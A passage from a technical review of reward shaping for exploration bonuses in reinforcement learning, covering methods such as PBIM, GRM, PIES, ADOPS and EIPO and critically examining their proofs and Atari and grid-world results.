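The theorem applies most directly to meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm trains a learning algorithm. Lidayan and colleagues tested this on two-armed bandits whose arms gave a reward with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, in random order. Each learner had ten pulls on each new bandit. Early in training, the learners explored too much. Adding a potential equal to the number of pulls of whichever arm had first given a reward reduced regret sooner, and training still converged to the optimal strategy.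 When the researchers instead added this number directly to the reward, the learners never reached the optimal regret. The bonus encouraged them to keep pulling the worse arm if it had given the first reward.

An ordinary agent, which learns one policy over many episodes, doesn't get this guarantee. After the shaping rewards within an episode cancel, the potential of the final history remains, and it depends on what the agent did. If φ counts the levers the agent has ever tried, a policy that tries a new one gains an advantage in that episode. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode would remove this advantage, but Lidayan and colleagues object to taking back all of the added reward, since what the agent observed remains useful in the next episode. They instead require a potential that never decreases and is bounded above, which gives only the approximate guarantee described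 earlier.

On Mountain Car, they based the potential on the largest distance the car had reached from the lowest point so far in training, with some smoothing. The car learned to reach the goal sooner than it did without shaping and didn't learn to avoid the goal. They suggest that the ordinary potential, based on the car's current distance, didn't help because the car soon lost the reward when it rolled back. The largest distance so far doesn't fall when the car rolls back.

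Prediction error can rise and fall, so it doesn't meet their condition. For curiosity, they propose combining two potentials. The first is a fixed model's prediction error in the current state, which is an ordinary potential. The second is the highest accuracy the learning model has reached on a fixed test set of transitions, which can't keep rising just because the agent is watching noise. The designer can occasionally replace the fixed model and the test set between episodes.

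## Making a novelty bonus cancel: PBIM, GRM, PIES and ADOPS

A designer with a novelty bonus that works may not want to replace it with a hand-designed potential. Several methods therefore keep the bonus but adjust it so that, at least in theory, it can't change which policies are optimal.

An early attempt by Harutyunyan and colleagues in 2015 didn't achieve this. Their agent learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each action in each state, equal to minus the long-run total of the bonus, and receives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) at each step. Suppose the agent in the exit example gets a bonus of 0.05 for staying, with γ = 0.99. If it stays forever, the potential for staying settles at −5, and every further step gives −4.95 + 5 = 0.05. This is the original bonus again, so the agent never leaves. The shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent would have to add Φ(s, a)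 back to each action's value whenever it compares them.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), by Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, exposed the error. In a grid of four squares, they gave the agent a bonus for moving away from the goal, and it never settled on the best route. Adding the potential back fixed this. But the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no bonus, even when the bonus rewarded moves towards the goal.

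### PBIM: one charge at the end

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced a method called Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation, or PBIM. In an episode with steps 0 to N − 1, the agent receives its usual bonus b_t on every step but the last. On the last step it gets no bonus and instead pays

(b₀ + γb₁ + … + γ^(N−2) b_{N−2}) / γ^(N−1).

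The division makes up for discounting, so the penalty exactly cancels the bonuses when both are discounted to the start of the episode. If the agent in the exit example stays for one step and then leaves, it receives a bonus of 0.05 and later a penalty of 0.05/0.99, or about 0.0505. Its return is 0.99, the same as without a bonus, so leaving at once is still better.

The bonus can't change the best choice later in an episode either. From step t on, the remaining bonuses and the charge add up to

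−(b₀ + γb₁ + … + γ^(t−1) b_{t−1}) / γ^t,

which depends only on bonuses the agent has already received. The proof assumes that no bonus depends on what the agent does afterwards. Forbes and colleagues note that ICM and RND meet this condition, while empowerment doesn't. The episode also has to end, because an agent that could stay in the room forever would never pay.

Even so, some learners can't settle on the optimal policy. Suppose the room has a time limit and the agent uses Q-learning, with one stored value per action. If it always leaves immediately, it learns that leaving is worth 1. It then values staying at 0.05 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, because the single stored value for leaving doesn't include the 0.0505 that the agent would have to give back by the next step. Staying now looks better, so the agent no longer leaves immediately. To avoid this, it needs to know how much it has to give back,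 either from an extra input or from a memory of the episode.

Forbes and colleagues point out a related problem with PBIM, that the agent may at first learn to avoid the goal. Novelty bonuses are usually positive, so PBIM rewards the agent throughout the episode and penalises it heavily at the end, which is also where the goal is. Their normalised version subtracts a running average from every bonus, so both the bonuses and the final penalty average about zero.

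They see the long delay before the bonus is cancelled as an advantage, because the agent takes longer to learn about the cancellation. On an easy task, the agent may still learn about it before solving the task, and the bonus then stops helping too soon.

### GRM: taking each bonus back sooner

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extends PBIM to a family of methods called Generalized Reward Matching (GRM). The designer can choose when to subtract each bonus from the agent's reward, and can spread the subtraction over several steps. The amounts subtracted must add up to exactly the original bonus, adjusted for discounting, and none can be subtracted before the agent receives that bonus.

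In the version they tested, the agent repays each bonus after D steps, or on the last step if that comes sooner. Between the first D steps and the last one, its added reward is

b_t − b_{t−D}/γ^D.

When D = 0, no bonus remains, and when D is at least N − 1, the method is PBIM. When D = 1, it is potential-based shaping, and the potential is the latest bonus divided by γ. In the exit example, the shaping reward is then 0.05 for the first step in the room, −0.0005 for each further step, and −0.0505 for leaving.

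With a fixed delay and a bounded bonus, GRM's bonuses and later deductions also add up to zero even if the run never ends. The published proof covers only episodic tasks, and Bahrpeyma describes GRM as restricted to them.

### Results in small worlds

Forbes and colleagues first tested the methods in DoorKey, a small grid where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. The bonus was β/n for the nth visit to a position within an episode, with separate counts for when the agent was carrying the key. Since the counts restart every episode, the bonus doesn't fade over the course of training. The agent used PPO and a network with memory, and trained for 10 million steps in episodes of up to 640 steps.

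Waiting for a step on a tile the agent has already visited n times adds a bonus of β/(n + 1) and reduces the discounted task reward by at most 1 − γ. With β = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the bonus exceeds the loss if the agent has visited the tile up to three times. With β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the bonus is at most 0.0025 and the loss is almost 0.01 near the goal, so waiting isn't worthwhile. The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training, with "never" for agents that kept running out of time.

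| Bonus | γ = 0.99, β = 0.005 | γ = 0.995, β = 0.02 | γ = 0.995, β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | never | never |
| Unconverted | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | never | never |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 36.2 | never | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

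At γ = 0.995 the agent needed a bonus to learn at all, but with the unconverted bonus it learned a slow route. GRM with a delay of ten steps removed nearly all of the excess steps. With β = 0.025, GRM also converged after about 1.2 million steps, compared with 6.1 million for the unconverted bonus. Normalised PBIM has the same guarantee as GRM, yet its agents took about 14 more steps than GRM's. PBIM without normalisation did no better than no bonus.

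Each figure appears to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the game. The paper's significance tests are therefore weak evidence of whether another run would give the same result. GRM with D = 1 failed at β = 0.02 but gave the shortest episodes at β = 0.025, and this difference may just be luck.

In the second task, cliff walking, the agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff. The reward is −100 for falling off, 100 for reaching the goal, and −1 for any other step. The best route takes 13 steps and returns 88. A tabular Q-learning agent doesn't need a bonus here, so the experimenters added one to see whether it would do harm. They used RND with a predictor that learned very slowly and multiplied its error by 1,000 to keep the bonus from fading.

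In the first PBIM paper, agents with plain RND or unnormalised PBIM never reached the goal, while those with normalised PBIM matched the return of an agent without a bonus. In the GRM paper, the RND agents did learn to reach the goal, but needed about 4,000 episodes to catch up with the others. Only the agents without a bonus and those using either version of GRM with D = 1 found the best route in all ten runs.

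The two papers' results differ more sharply on a longer cliff, in a grid 50 tiles wide. No agent in the first paper learned a stable route in 10,000 episodes, while every kind of agent in the second, including the one without a bonus, came close to the best route. The stated settings are the same, so the difference presumably lies in the code. The cliff results are therefore weak evidence for any ranking of the methods.

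### PIES: fading the bonus out on a schedule

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, or PIES. The agent learns its action values Q from the task reward alone. It separately learns A(s, a), the long-run total of the bonus, and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. In the exit example with a bonus of 0.05, staying looks better as long as 0.05ξ is more than 0.01. If C is 50 and the estimates are accurate, the agent switches to leaving after about 40 episodes.

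Because Q never includes the bonus, the agent has no old bonuses to unlearn. Once ξ is zero, it is an ordinary learner that starts with some experience. It converges under the usual conditions, but it has to keep trying every action without the bonus to help.

The designer also has to choose C before knowing how long exploration will take. In the grid of four squares, Behboudian and colleagues picked the best of several values for each kind of advice, which was 5 for misleading advice and 50 for good advice. PIES found the best route in both cases. With good advice, it also sped up learning in a larger grid and in balancing a pole on a cart. (EIPO, a method that adjusts the bonus weight automatically, avoids a fixed schedule but doesn't guarantee unchanged optimal policies.)

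### ADOPS: correcting only the harmful part

PBIM and GRM cancel the whole bonus, including any harmless part. Forbes, Wang and colleagues illustrate this in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) with a bonus equal to the task reward. This bonus doubles every return, which doesn't change the ranking of policies, but GRM would still cancel it completely.

Their alternative, ADOPS, keeps separate estimates for the task and the bonus, as RND does. V_E and V_I are the values of the agent's current policy for each, and Q_E and Q_I are the corresponding values of taking a particular action first, where

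Q_I = b + γV_I(next state).

ADOPS adds a correction to the bonus:

- If Q_E < V_E, the correction is min(0, V_E + V_I − Q_E − Q_I − ε).
- If Q_E ≥ V_E, the correction is max(0, V_E + V_I − Q_E − Q_I).

Here ε is a small positive number. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy, its combined value must also be lower, so ADOPS reduces the bonus when necessary. If the action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS increases the bonus when the combined value would otherwise be too low. In all other cases, ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged. The method doesn't require episodes to end and allows bonuses that depend on future actions.

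Suppose the agent in the exit example always leaves at once, so that V_E = 1 and V_I = 0. Staying for one step has a task value of 0.99. With a bonus of 0.005, the sum is 0.995, which is less than 1, so ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged. With a bonus of 0.05, the sum would be 1.04, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.01, which makes staying worth 1 − ε.

The ranking is now correct, but leaving is better by only ε, which was 0.0000001 in the experiments. For the task, it was better by 0.01, and potential-based shaping would have kept that margin. The proof allows a larger ε, but with the one used in the experiments, even a very small error in the value estimates can reverse the ranking.

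### What the ADOPS proof assumes

The main theorem is that ADOPS preserves the set of optimal policies. The proof uses the exact values of the current policy and assumes that the learner converges only to "stable" policies.

To see why the second assumption is necessary, suppose the agent always stays. Then V_E = 0 and V_I = 5, while leaving is worth 1 for the task and brings no bonus. ADOPS therefore adds 4 for leaving, which makes the combined value of leaving 5, the same as staying, so the agent has no reason to switch.

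The stability assumption rules out this outcome. A policy is unstable if the agent could change its action in one state so that the new action is no worse before the change and the old one is strictly worse after it. Always staying is unstable because leaving is equally good while the agent always stays, and staying is worse by ε once the agent always leaves. Forbes and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because an agent that tries small changes to its policy should discover the better action. But this might take a very long time when the margin is ε.

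The assumption of exact values is harder to accept. An agent that has never left the room would already have to know that leaving is worth 1, which is what exploration is supposed to find out. Early in a game with sparse rewards, all the estimated task values are close to zero, so small errors largely determine which actions ADOPS treats as worse than the current policy.

Forbes and colleagues argue that bounded errors in learned value estimates carry over to the result, but they don't derive how small the errors must be to preserve the ranking. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that ADOPS preserves the optimal policies when neural networks estimate the values, as they did in the experiment.

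Forbes and colleagues also tested a variant, ADOPES, which multiplies the correction by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training. The agent starts with the ordinary bonus, and the correction takes full effect only after the value estimates have had time to improve.

### The test in Montezuma's Revenge

The 2025 paper compared all these methods in Montezuma's Revenge, using PPO with RND as the underlying bonus. The experimenters divided the game's rewards by 1,000 instead of capping each at 1, as the RND paper had, because a cap can itself change which policy is best. They ran each version of PBIM once, each version of GRM ten times, and every other method, including plain RND, 20 times.

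Neither version of PBIM ever scored a point. The agents almost immediately became certain of one action, which was to stand still.

The final charge explains this. PBIM in effect lends the agent its bonuses at interest, since each repayment grows by a factor of 1/γ per step. After 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, the charge is

1/0.99⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 23,000

times the discounted sum of the bonuses. With a bonus of 0.05 per step, the agent would collect about 50 in total and then pay about 115,000. Seen from the start of the episode, that charge is worth only 5. But the value network also trains on states near the end, where the charge is barely discounted, and such huge errors can overwhelm everything else it has learned.

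Episodes in the experiment could last 4,500 steps, which makes the factor about 4 × 10¹⁹. Forbes and colleagues found rewards of roughly this size in their runs. Normalisation doesn't solve the problem, because any difference from the average grows at the same rate. A difference of 0.001 on the first step becomes a penalty of 23 after 1,000 steps.

A higher discount factor would make the multiplier on the charge much smaller. At γ = 0.999, the multiplier for 4,500 steps is only about 90, but plain RND had done worse in this game when the bonus used that discount factor. In DoorKey, the multiplier was at most 615 at γ = 0.99 and 25 at γ = 0.995. PBIM without normalisation failed there only at γ = 0.995, where the multiplier was smaller, so the growth of the charge was probably not the cause.

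The experimenters first ran GRM once at each of several delays and found that shorter delays did better. They chose D = 1, which still scored significantly less than plain RND, with normalisation (p = 0.009) and without it (p = 0.031). The low score can't be due to the subtracted amount growing too large, because after one step it is only 1 percent larger than the bonus. A likelier reason is that the agent loses each bonus almost at once, which leaves little incentive to seek out new places.

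Unlike the original, the version of PIES in this test scaled the RND bonus itself, reducing the weight to zero by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, but its scores fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. It finished below plain RND, though the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.059).

In the second half of training, the PIES agent received only the task reward, so its optimal policies were by definition those of the task. Plain RND had no such guarantee but ended up with higher scores. Preserving the optimal policies therefore doesn't ensure that the agent reaches a good one, even when it has already learned to play fairly well. Without the bonus, the agent probably found too few rewards to maintain what it had learned, much like Pathak and colleagues' Mario agent. Forbes and colleagues tried only one schedule, and a slower one might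 have worked better.

All three ADOPS variants scored higher on average than plain RND and significantly higher than PIES. ADOPES had the highest average and beat RND with p = 0.038. The third variant, ADOPES with half the usual bonus, learned faster than the other runs.

ADOPES's advantage over RND is less certain than its advantage over PIES. Adjusting for the three variants compared with RND would raise the p-value for ADOPES to about 0.11. The good start of PIES and the fast learning with half the bonus also suggest that the standard RND weight was too high for this setup, as Forbes and colleagues note. ADOPES reduces some bonuses, so it might have helped partly by making the bonus smaller overall. The comparison didn't include a run of plain RND with half the bonus, which could have tested this.

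The 2025 paper tested ADOPS only in Montezuma's Revenge and did not measure how close any agent came to an optimal policy. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review lists PBIM, GRM and ADOPS among the methods that preserve optimality, but this remains untested for ADOPS with learned values. DoorKey and cliff walking would be better tests because their best routes are known. The same group at North Carolina State University developed all three methods and ran all of these experiments on them.

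## Across many Atari games: how often a bonus hurts, and EIPO's constraint

Exploration bonuses help in Montezuma's Revenge because an agent without one rarely finds a reward. In most Atari games, points are easy to find from the start, so a bonus helps less and may distract the agent. A designer facing a new task often doesn't know in advance how hard its rewards are to find.

### Four bonuses on the same agent

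Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, compared four bonuses on 60 Atari games: RND, ICM and pseudo-counts from two density models, the original one (CTS) and a neural network (PixelCNN). They added each bonus to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and left the rest of the agent unchanged, including its ε-greedy exploration. The baseline was the same agent without a bonus, so the comparison isolates the effect of the bonus. The researchers also tested NoisyNets, which explores by adding random noise to the network's weights and doesn't change the reward.

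They tuned each bonus's weight on Montezuma's Revenge. After 200 million frames, RND and both kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points on that game, far more than ε-greedy. ICM did only slightly better than ε-greedy.

The advantage mostly disappeared in other games. On six other games that Bellemare and colleagues had classified as hard to explore, the bonuses made no visible difference, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy exploration did clearly better. On a set of five mostly easy games, RND and ICM only matched ε-greedy exploration, and CTS did worse on every game except Seaquest. Over the full suite, the bonuses raised performance on a few games and lowered it by about as much on others. NoisyNets gave the most consistent improvements, which Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) attribute to its training on the true reward in an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based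 Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*.

The conclusions stayed the same when the experimenters chose new weights for CTS and RND on five other games, in case the original weights were wrong for easy games. For both bonuses, however, the best weight was the smallest tried in this second search, so an even smaller one might have done better. (A weight of zero is just ε-greedy exploration.) Longer training didn't help much either. With a billion frames, scores kept rising on the easier games but mostly levelled off or fell on the hard ones. Only RND on Montezuma's Revenge clearly benefited.

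Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may make bonuses redundant. It replays some stored experiences more often than others, so it can learn a lot from a rare event without a bonus that encourages the agent to repeat it.

### RND against the task reward alone

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, ran a similar comparison with PPO as the learning algorithm and at least five runs per game. Across the 60 games in their table of average scores, PPO with RND scored higher than PPO alone on 29, lower on 29 and the same on two. They also estimated that a randomly chosen run with RND beats a randomly chosen run without a bonus on the same game with probability 0.49, averaged over games (95 percent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52).

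Many of the differences were small, but some were large in either direction. The table shows a few examples, along with three methods that normalise the task reward (rescale it by how much it varies). Decoupled-RND and EIPO are described below.

| Game | No bonus | RND | RND, normalised task reward | Decoupled-RND | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,485 |
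| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,439 | 1,146 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 9,965 | 4,929 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 14,996 | 15,352 |
| Elevator Action | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 42,557 | 48,303 |

Chen and colleagues use James Bond as their main example of harm from a bonus. But normalising the task reward removed the whole loss in that game, even though the agent still received the bonus, while it removed very little of the loss in Elevator Action.

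The effect of a bonus also depends on the learning algorithm. In Venture, RND multiplied PPO's score by eleven, but none of the bonuses made a visible difference to Rainbow.

### How EIPO sets the weight

Chen and colleagues developed Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) to adjust the balance between the task reward and the bonus during training. Write J(π) for the expected task return of a policy π, B(π) for its expected bonus total, and J* for the highest task return any policy can achieve. EIPO starts from a constrained problem:

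maximise J(π) + B(π), subject to J(π) = J*.

A policy that solves this is optimal for the task by definition. The bonus only decides between policies that are equally good for the task. To turn the constraint into something an agent can train on, EIPO adds a penalty for falling short of J*, weighted by a multiplier α ≥ 0:

J(π) + B(π) + α(J(π) − J*).

Since J* is a constant, the agent in effect maximises the bonus total plus (1 + α) times the task return, so a higher α gives the task reward more weight.

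The agent doesn't know J*, so EIPO trains two policies. The mixed policy maximises the weighted sum, and the task-only policy is meant to maximise the task return and so provide an estimate of J*. Training alternates between two stages:

1. The agent collects data with the task-only policy and uses them to improve the mixed policy.
2. The agent collects data with the mixed policy and uses them to improve the task-only policy.

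EIPO changes stage when the current one stops making progress. After each round of improving the mixed policy, it also updates the multiplier:

α ← α − 0.005 × (J(mixed policy) − J(task-only policy)).

α rises when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, and falls when it earns more, because exploration then appears to be helping.

Suppose the agent in the exit example gets a bonus of 0.05 per step for staying, with γ = 0.99. Waiting one step reduces task reward by 0.01. That reward is now weighted by 1 + α, so the mixed policy stays as long as α is below 4. If the task-only policy leaves at once, it earns 1 more than the mixed policy, and α rises by 0.005 per update. Starting at 0.5, as in the experiments, α reaches 4 after 700 updates, after which the mixed policy leaves too.

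### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over

This calculation assumes that the task-only policy has already learned from the reward of 1 for leaving the room. If neither policy has ever left, both receive 0 reward, so α stays at 0.5 and the mixed policy stays in the room. EIPO can compare the mixed policy only with the best task-only policy it has found, which may be far from optimal.

Even when the task-only policy is right, EIPO only approximates the two returns. To save data, it estimates one policy's return from the other's experience, assuming that the two policies are similar. In the exit example they are opposites. Data from a policy that nearly always leaves contain at most an occasional single step of waiting, which lowers the return by 0.01. The published formula therefore estimates the difference between the policies' returns as 0.01 instead of 1, and α would need about 70,000 updates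 to reach 4. In most games, the experimenters trained for only 3,000 iterations and updated α less than once per iteration.

The published update for the task-only policy has a further problem. It scores each step by

α × task reward + γV(next state) − V(current state),

where V is the mixed policy's value, including bonuses. The last two terms are potential-based shaping, which cancels over a complete run. But EIPO applies the score one step at a time to data from the mixed policy, and then they don't cancel. If the mixed policy stays forever, V is 5 in the room and 0 outside. With α = 0.5, staying for one step scores 4.95 − 5 = −0.05 and leaving scores 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. The update therefore pushes the task-only policy towards staying, although leaving is the better choice for the task. An additional objective in the other stage trains this policy on the task reward alone and pushes it back.

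The derivation also includes a penalty for differences between the two policies. Since this penalty is intractable, EIPO replaces it with PPO's usual clipping of large changes in action probabilities, which doesn't provide the same guarantee.

### EIPO's results

EIPO nevertheless did well in the experiments. A run of EIPO with RND beat a run without a bonus with probability 0.65 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67). EIPO also beat a version of RND whose weight declined on a fixed schedule, with probability 0.59. In most games, α rose during training, which moved the agent from exploration towards the task reward. In some games it fell, and on Carnival, EIPO's score jumped near the end of training as α fell.

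Chen and colleagues state that EIPO matched or beat PPO without a bonus in every game. But by the average scores in their table, EIPO scored higher on 44 games, the same on four and lower on 12. The shortfalls were mostly modest, such as 14 percent on Amidar and 13 percent on Asterix, and some may be due to chance.

They also tested whether EIPO keeps RND's gains, using the 30 games they classified as wins for RND over PPO alone. They divided each method's score by PPO's, after subtracting a random policy's score from both. EIPO's mean was 436 and RND's was 385. But almost all of both figures comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where PPO averaged only 0.2 points, so RND's 2,280 points count as more than 10,000. The medians, 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for RND, are more informative. The choice of games favours RND, because it includes any that RND won by luck. But in Gopher, EIPO lost all of RND's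 gain and scored less than PPO alone.

With ICM as the bonus, the results were less consistent. In Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, and ICM gave a high bonus for this. EIPO reduced the resulting loss of score. In Enduro, EIPO couldn't suppress the bonus enough and did poorly. Chen and colleagues used the same settings as for RND, so different settings might have worked better.

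### A separate policy for the task

Another approach is to collect data with a bonus-driven policy and train a second policy on the same data with the task reward alone. Decoupled Reinforcement Learning, by Schäfer and colleagues, works this way. Never Give Up, by Badia and colleagues, trains a family of policies with different bonus weights, one of which is zero. In both methods, the designer then uses the policy trained without a bonus. Its objective is the task reward, so the policies that are optimal under that objective are optimal for the task, however large or persistent the bonus is for the other policies.

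The task-only policy faces a new risk because it learns from actions chosen by another policy. Like a policy read out after training, it may overestimate an action's value and never correct the error, because the exploring policy decides which actions to try. Reweighting the data can correct for the difference between the policies, but the resulting estimates have high variance. In the earlier example of twenty rooms, only about one random run in a million matches the optimal policy, and that run needs a weight of about a million.

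Chen and colleagues' Decoupled-RND adds a penalty that keeps the exploring policy close to the task-only one. The penalty makes the data more relevant but restricts exploration, which may be why Decoupled-RND scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. Because their version is an adaptation, this score is weak evidence about the original method.

### What a lower score can mean

Besides biasing the trained policy, a persistent bonus can slow learning by making the agent explore what it already understands, as Caron and colleagues point out. A reader can't distinguish these two harms from a final score alone.

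Scores at several points in training help a little in distinguishing a delay from lasting harm. On Bank Heist, Taïga and colleagues' CTS agent had 427 points after 10 million frames, compared with 902 for ε-greedy exploration. After 50 million frames it was slightly ahead, with 1,155 against 1,114, so the bonus had only slowed it down. On Robotank, the CTS agent had 1.8 points against 22.5 after 10 million frames and 4.6 against 62.2 after 50 million, which could reflect either a delay or lasting harm. For the full suite, Taïga and colleagues compare areas under the learning curves, which count a delay as a loss even if the agent catches up completely.

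The bonus is sometimes too small for a changed optimum to explain a large drop in score. The weight for CTS was 0.0005, so once a screen's pseudo-count reaches 1, its bonus is at most 0.0005. At γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of such bonuses is at most 0.05, and by the earlier loss limit, the best policy for the combined reward loses no more than that in task return. If rewards are capped at 1 and good play earns a point every 50 steps, its value is always at least 1.5, so a changed optimum could reduce it by only about 3 percent. A much larger drop in such a game must have another cause. The limit is less helpful in a game with sparse rewards, because a reward 300 steps away adds only 0.05 to the value.

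### A fairer test

To test whether a bonus hurts, the experimenter should score agents by task reward alone, in its original units. Any capping or normalising of rewards during training should be the same for agents with and without a bonus.

Testing whether a bonus hurts requires a baseline that can learn the task without one. PPO alone scored 0.2 on Montezuma's Revenge, so comparing against it there couldn't reveal a loss. The test also needs several bonus weights, because harm can begin abruptly at a threshold, as in the exit example, and doesn't always grow with the weight. When Chen and colleagues varied RND's weight on James Bond, an agent with a large bonus did better than one with a very small bonus.

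Removing the bonus late in training provides further evidence. Once the agent's score levels off, the experimenter can copy the agent and train one copy with the bonus and the other without it. If only the copy without the bonus improves, the bonus was limiting its score. If neither improves, the agent may be stuck for another reason. If the copy without the bonus gets worse, as happened with PIES in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent still needed the bonus to find rewards.

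A more direct check is to freeze the bonus and compare policies trained with and without it on the combined reward that the bonus-trained agent was supposed to maximise, using the same discounting as in training. Suppose the policy trained without a bonus earns 10 in task reward and would collect 1 in bonuses, while the bonus-trained policy earns only 8 in task reward. If the bonus-trained policy collects 4 in bonuses, its total is 12 against 11, so the policy that is worse for the task scores higher on the combined reward. If it collects only 2, its total is 10, so the agent has failed to maximise the combined reward.

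### Newer benchmarks

Recent studies meet more of these conditions, though in small grid tasks instead of Atari games. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supplied a protocol for comparing bonuses in such tasks. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues adapted it and chose mostly maps that agents can learn without a bonus, so that they had a baseline. They also tuned the bonus weight separately for each map and method.

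Agents trained with a bonus can score lower even when the bonus doesn't change which policy is optimal. On the map with two doors, agents with the entropy bonus ended up with a poor policy, but the chosen weight was only 0.000001. With six actions, the entropy is at most 1.79, so the bonus's discounted total was below 0.0002 unless the code rescaled it. A good policy on these maps earns close to 1, so this bonus couldn't make a poor policy optimal. The failures must have come from chance or from some side effect on training.

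Malegaonkar and colleagues ran every combination of bonus, network and reward ten times and measured success with the agents' random exploration switched off. On the hidden-path task, the same bonus at the same weight could help or hurt the same network, depending on the reward. E3B raised the success of one network, RetNet, from 16 to 56 percent when only the goal gave a reward, but lowered it from 75 to 61 percent when progress along the path also gave one. E3B also significantly lowered the success of three of the other four networks with a memory. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to interference between two rewards that both arrive at nearly every step.

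Both studies kept each bonus's weight fixed throughout training, so neither can tell whether the agents would have recovered once the bonus was gone.
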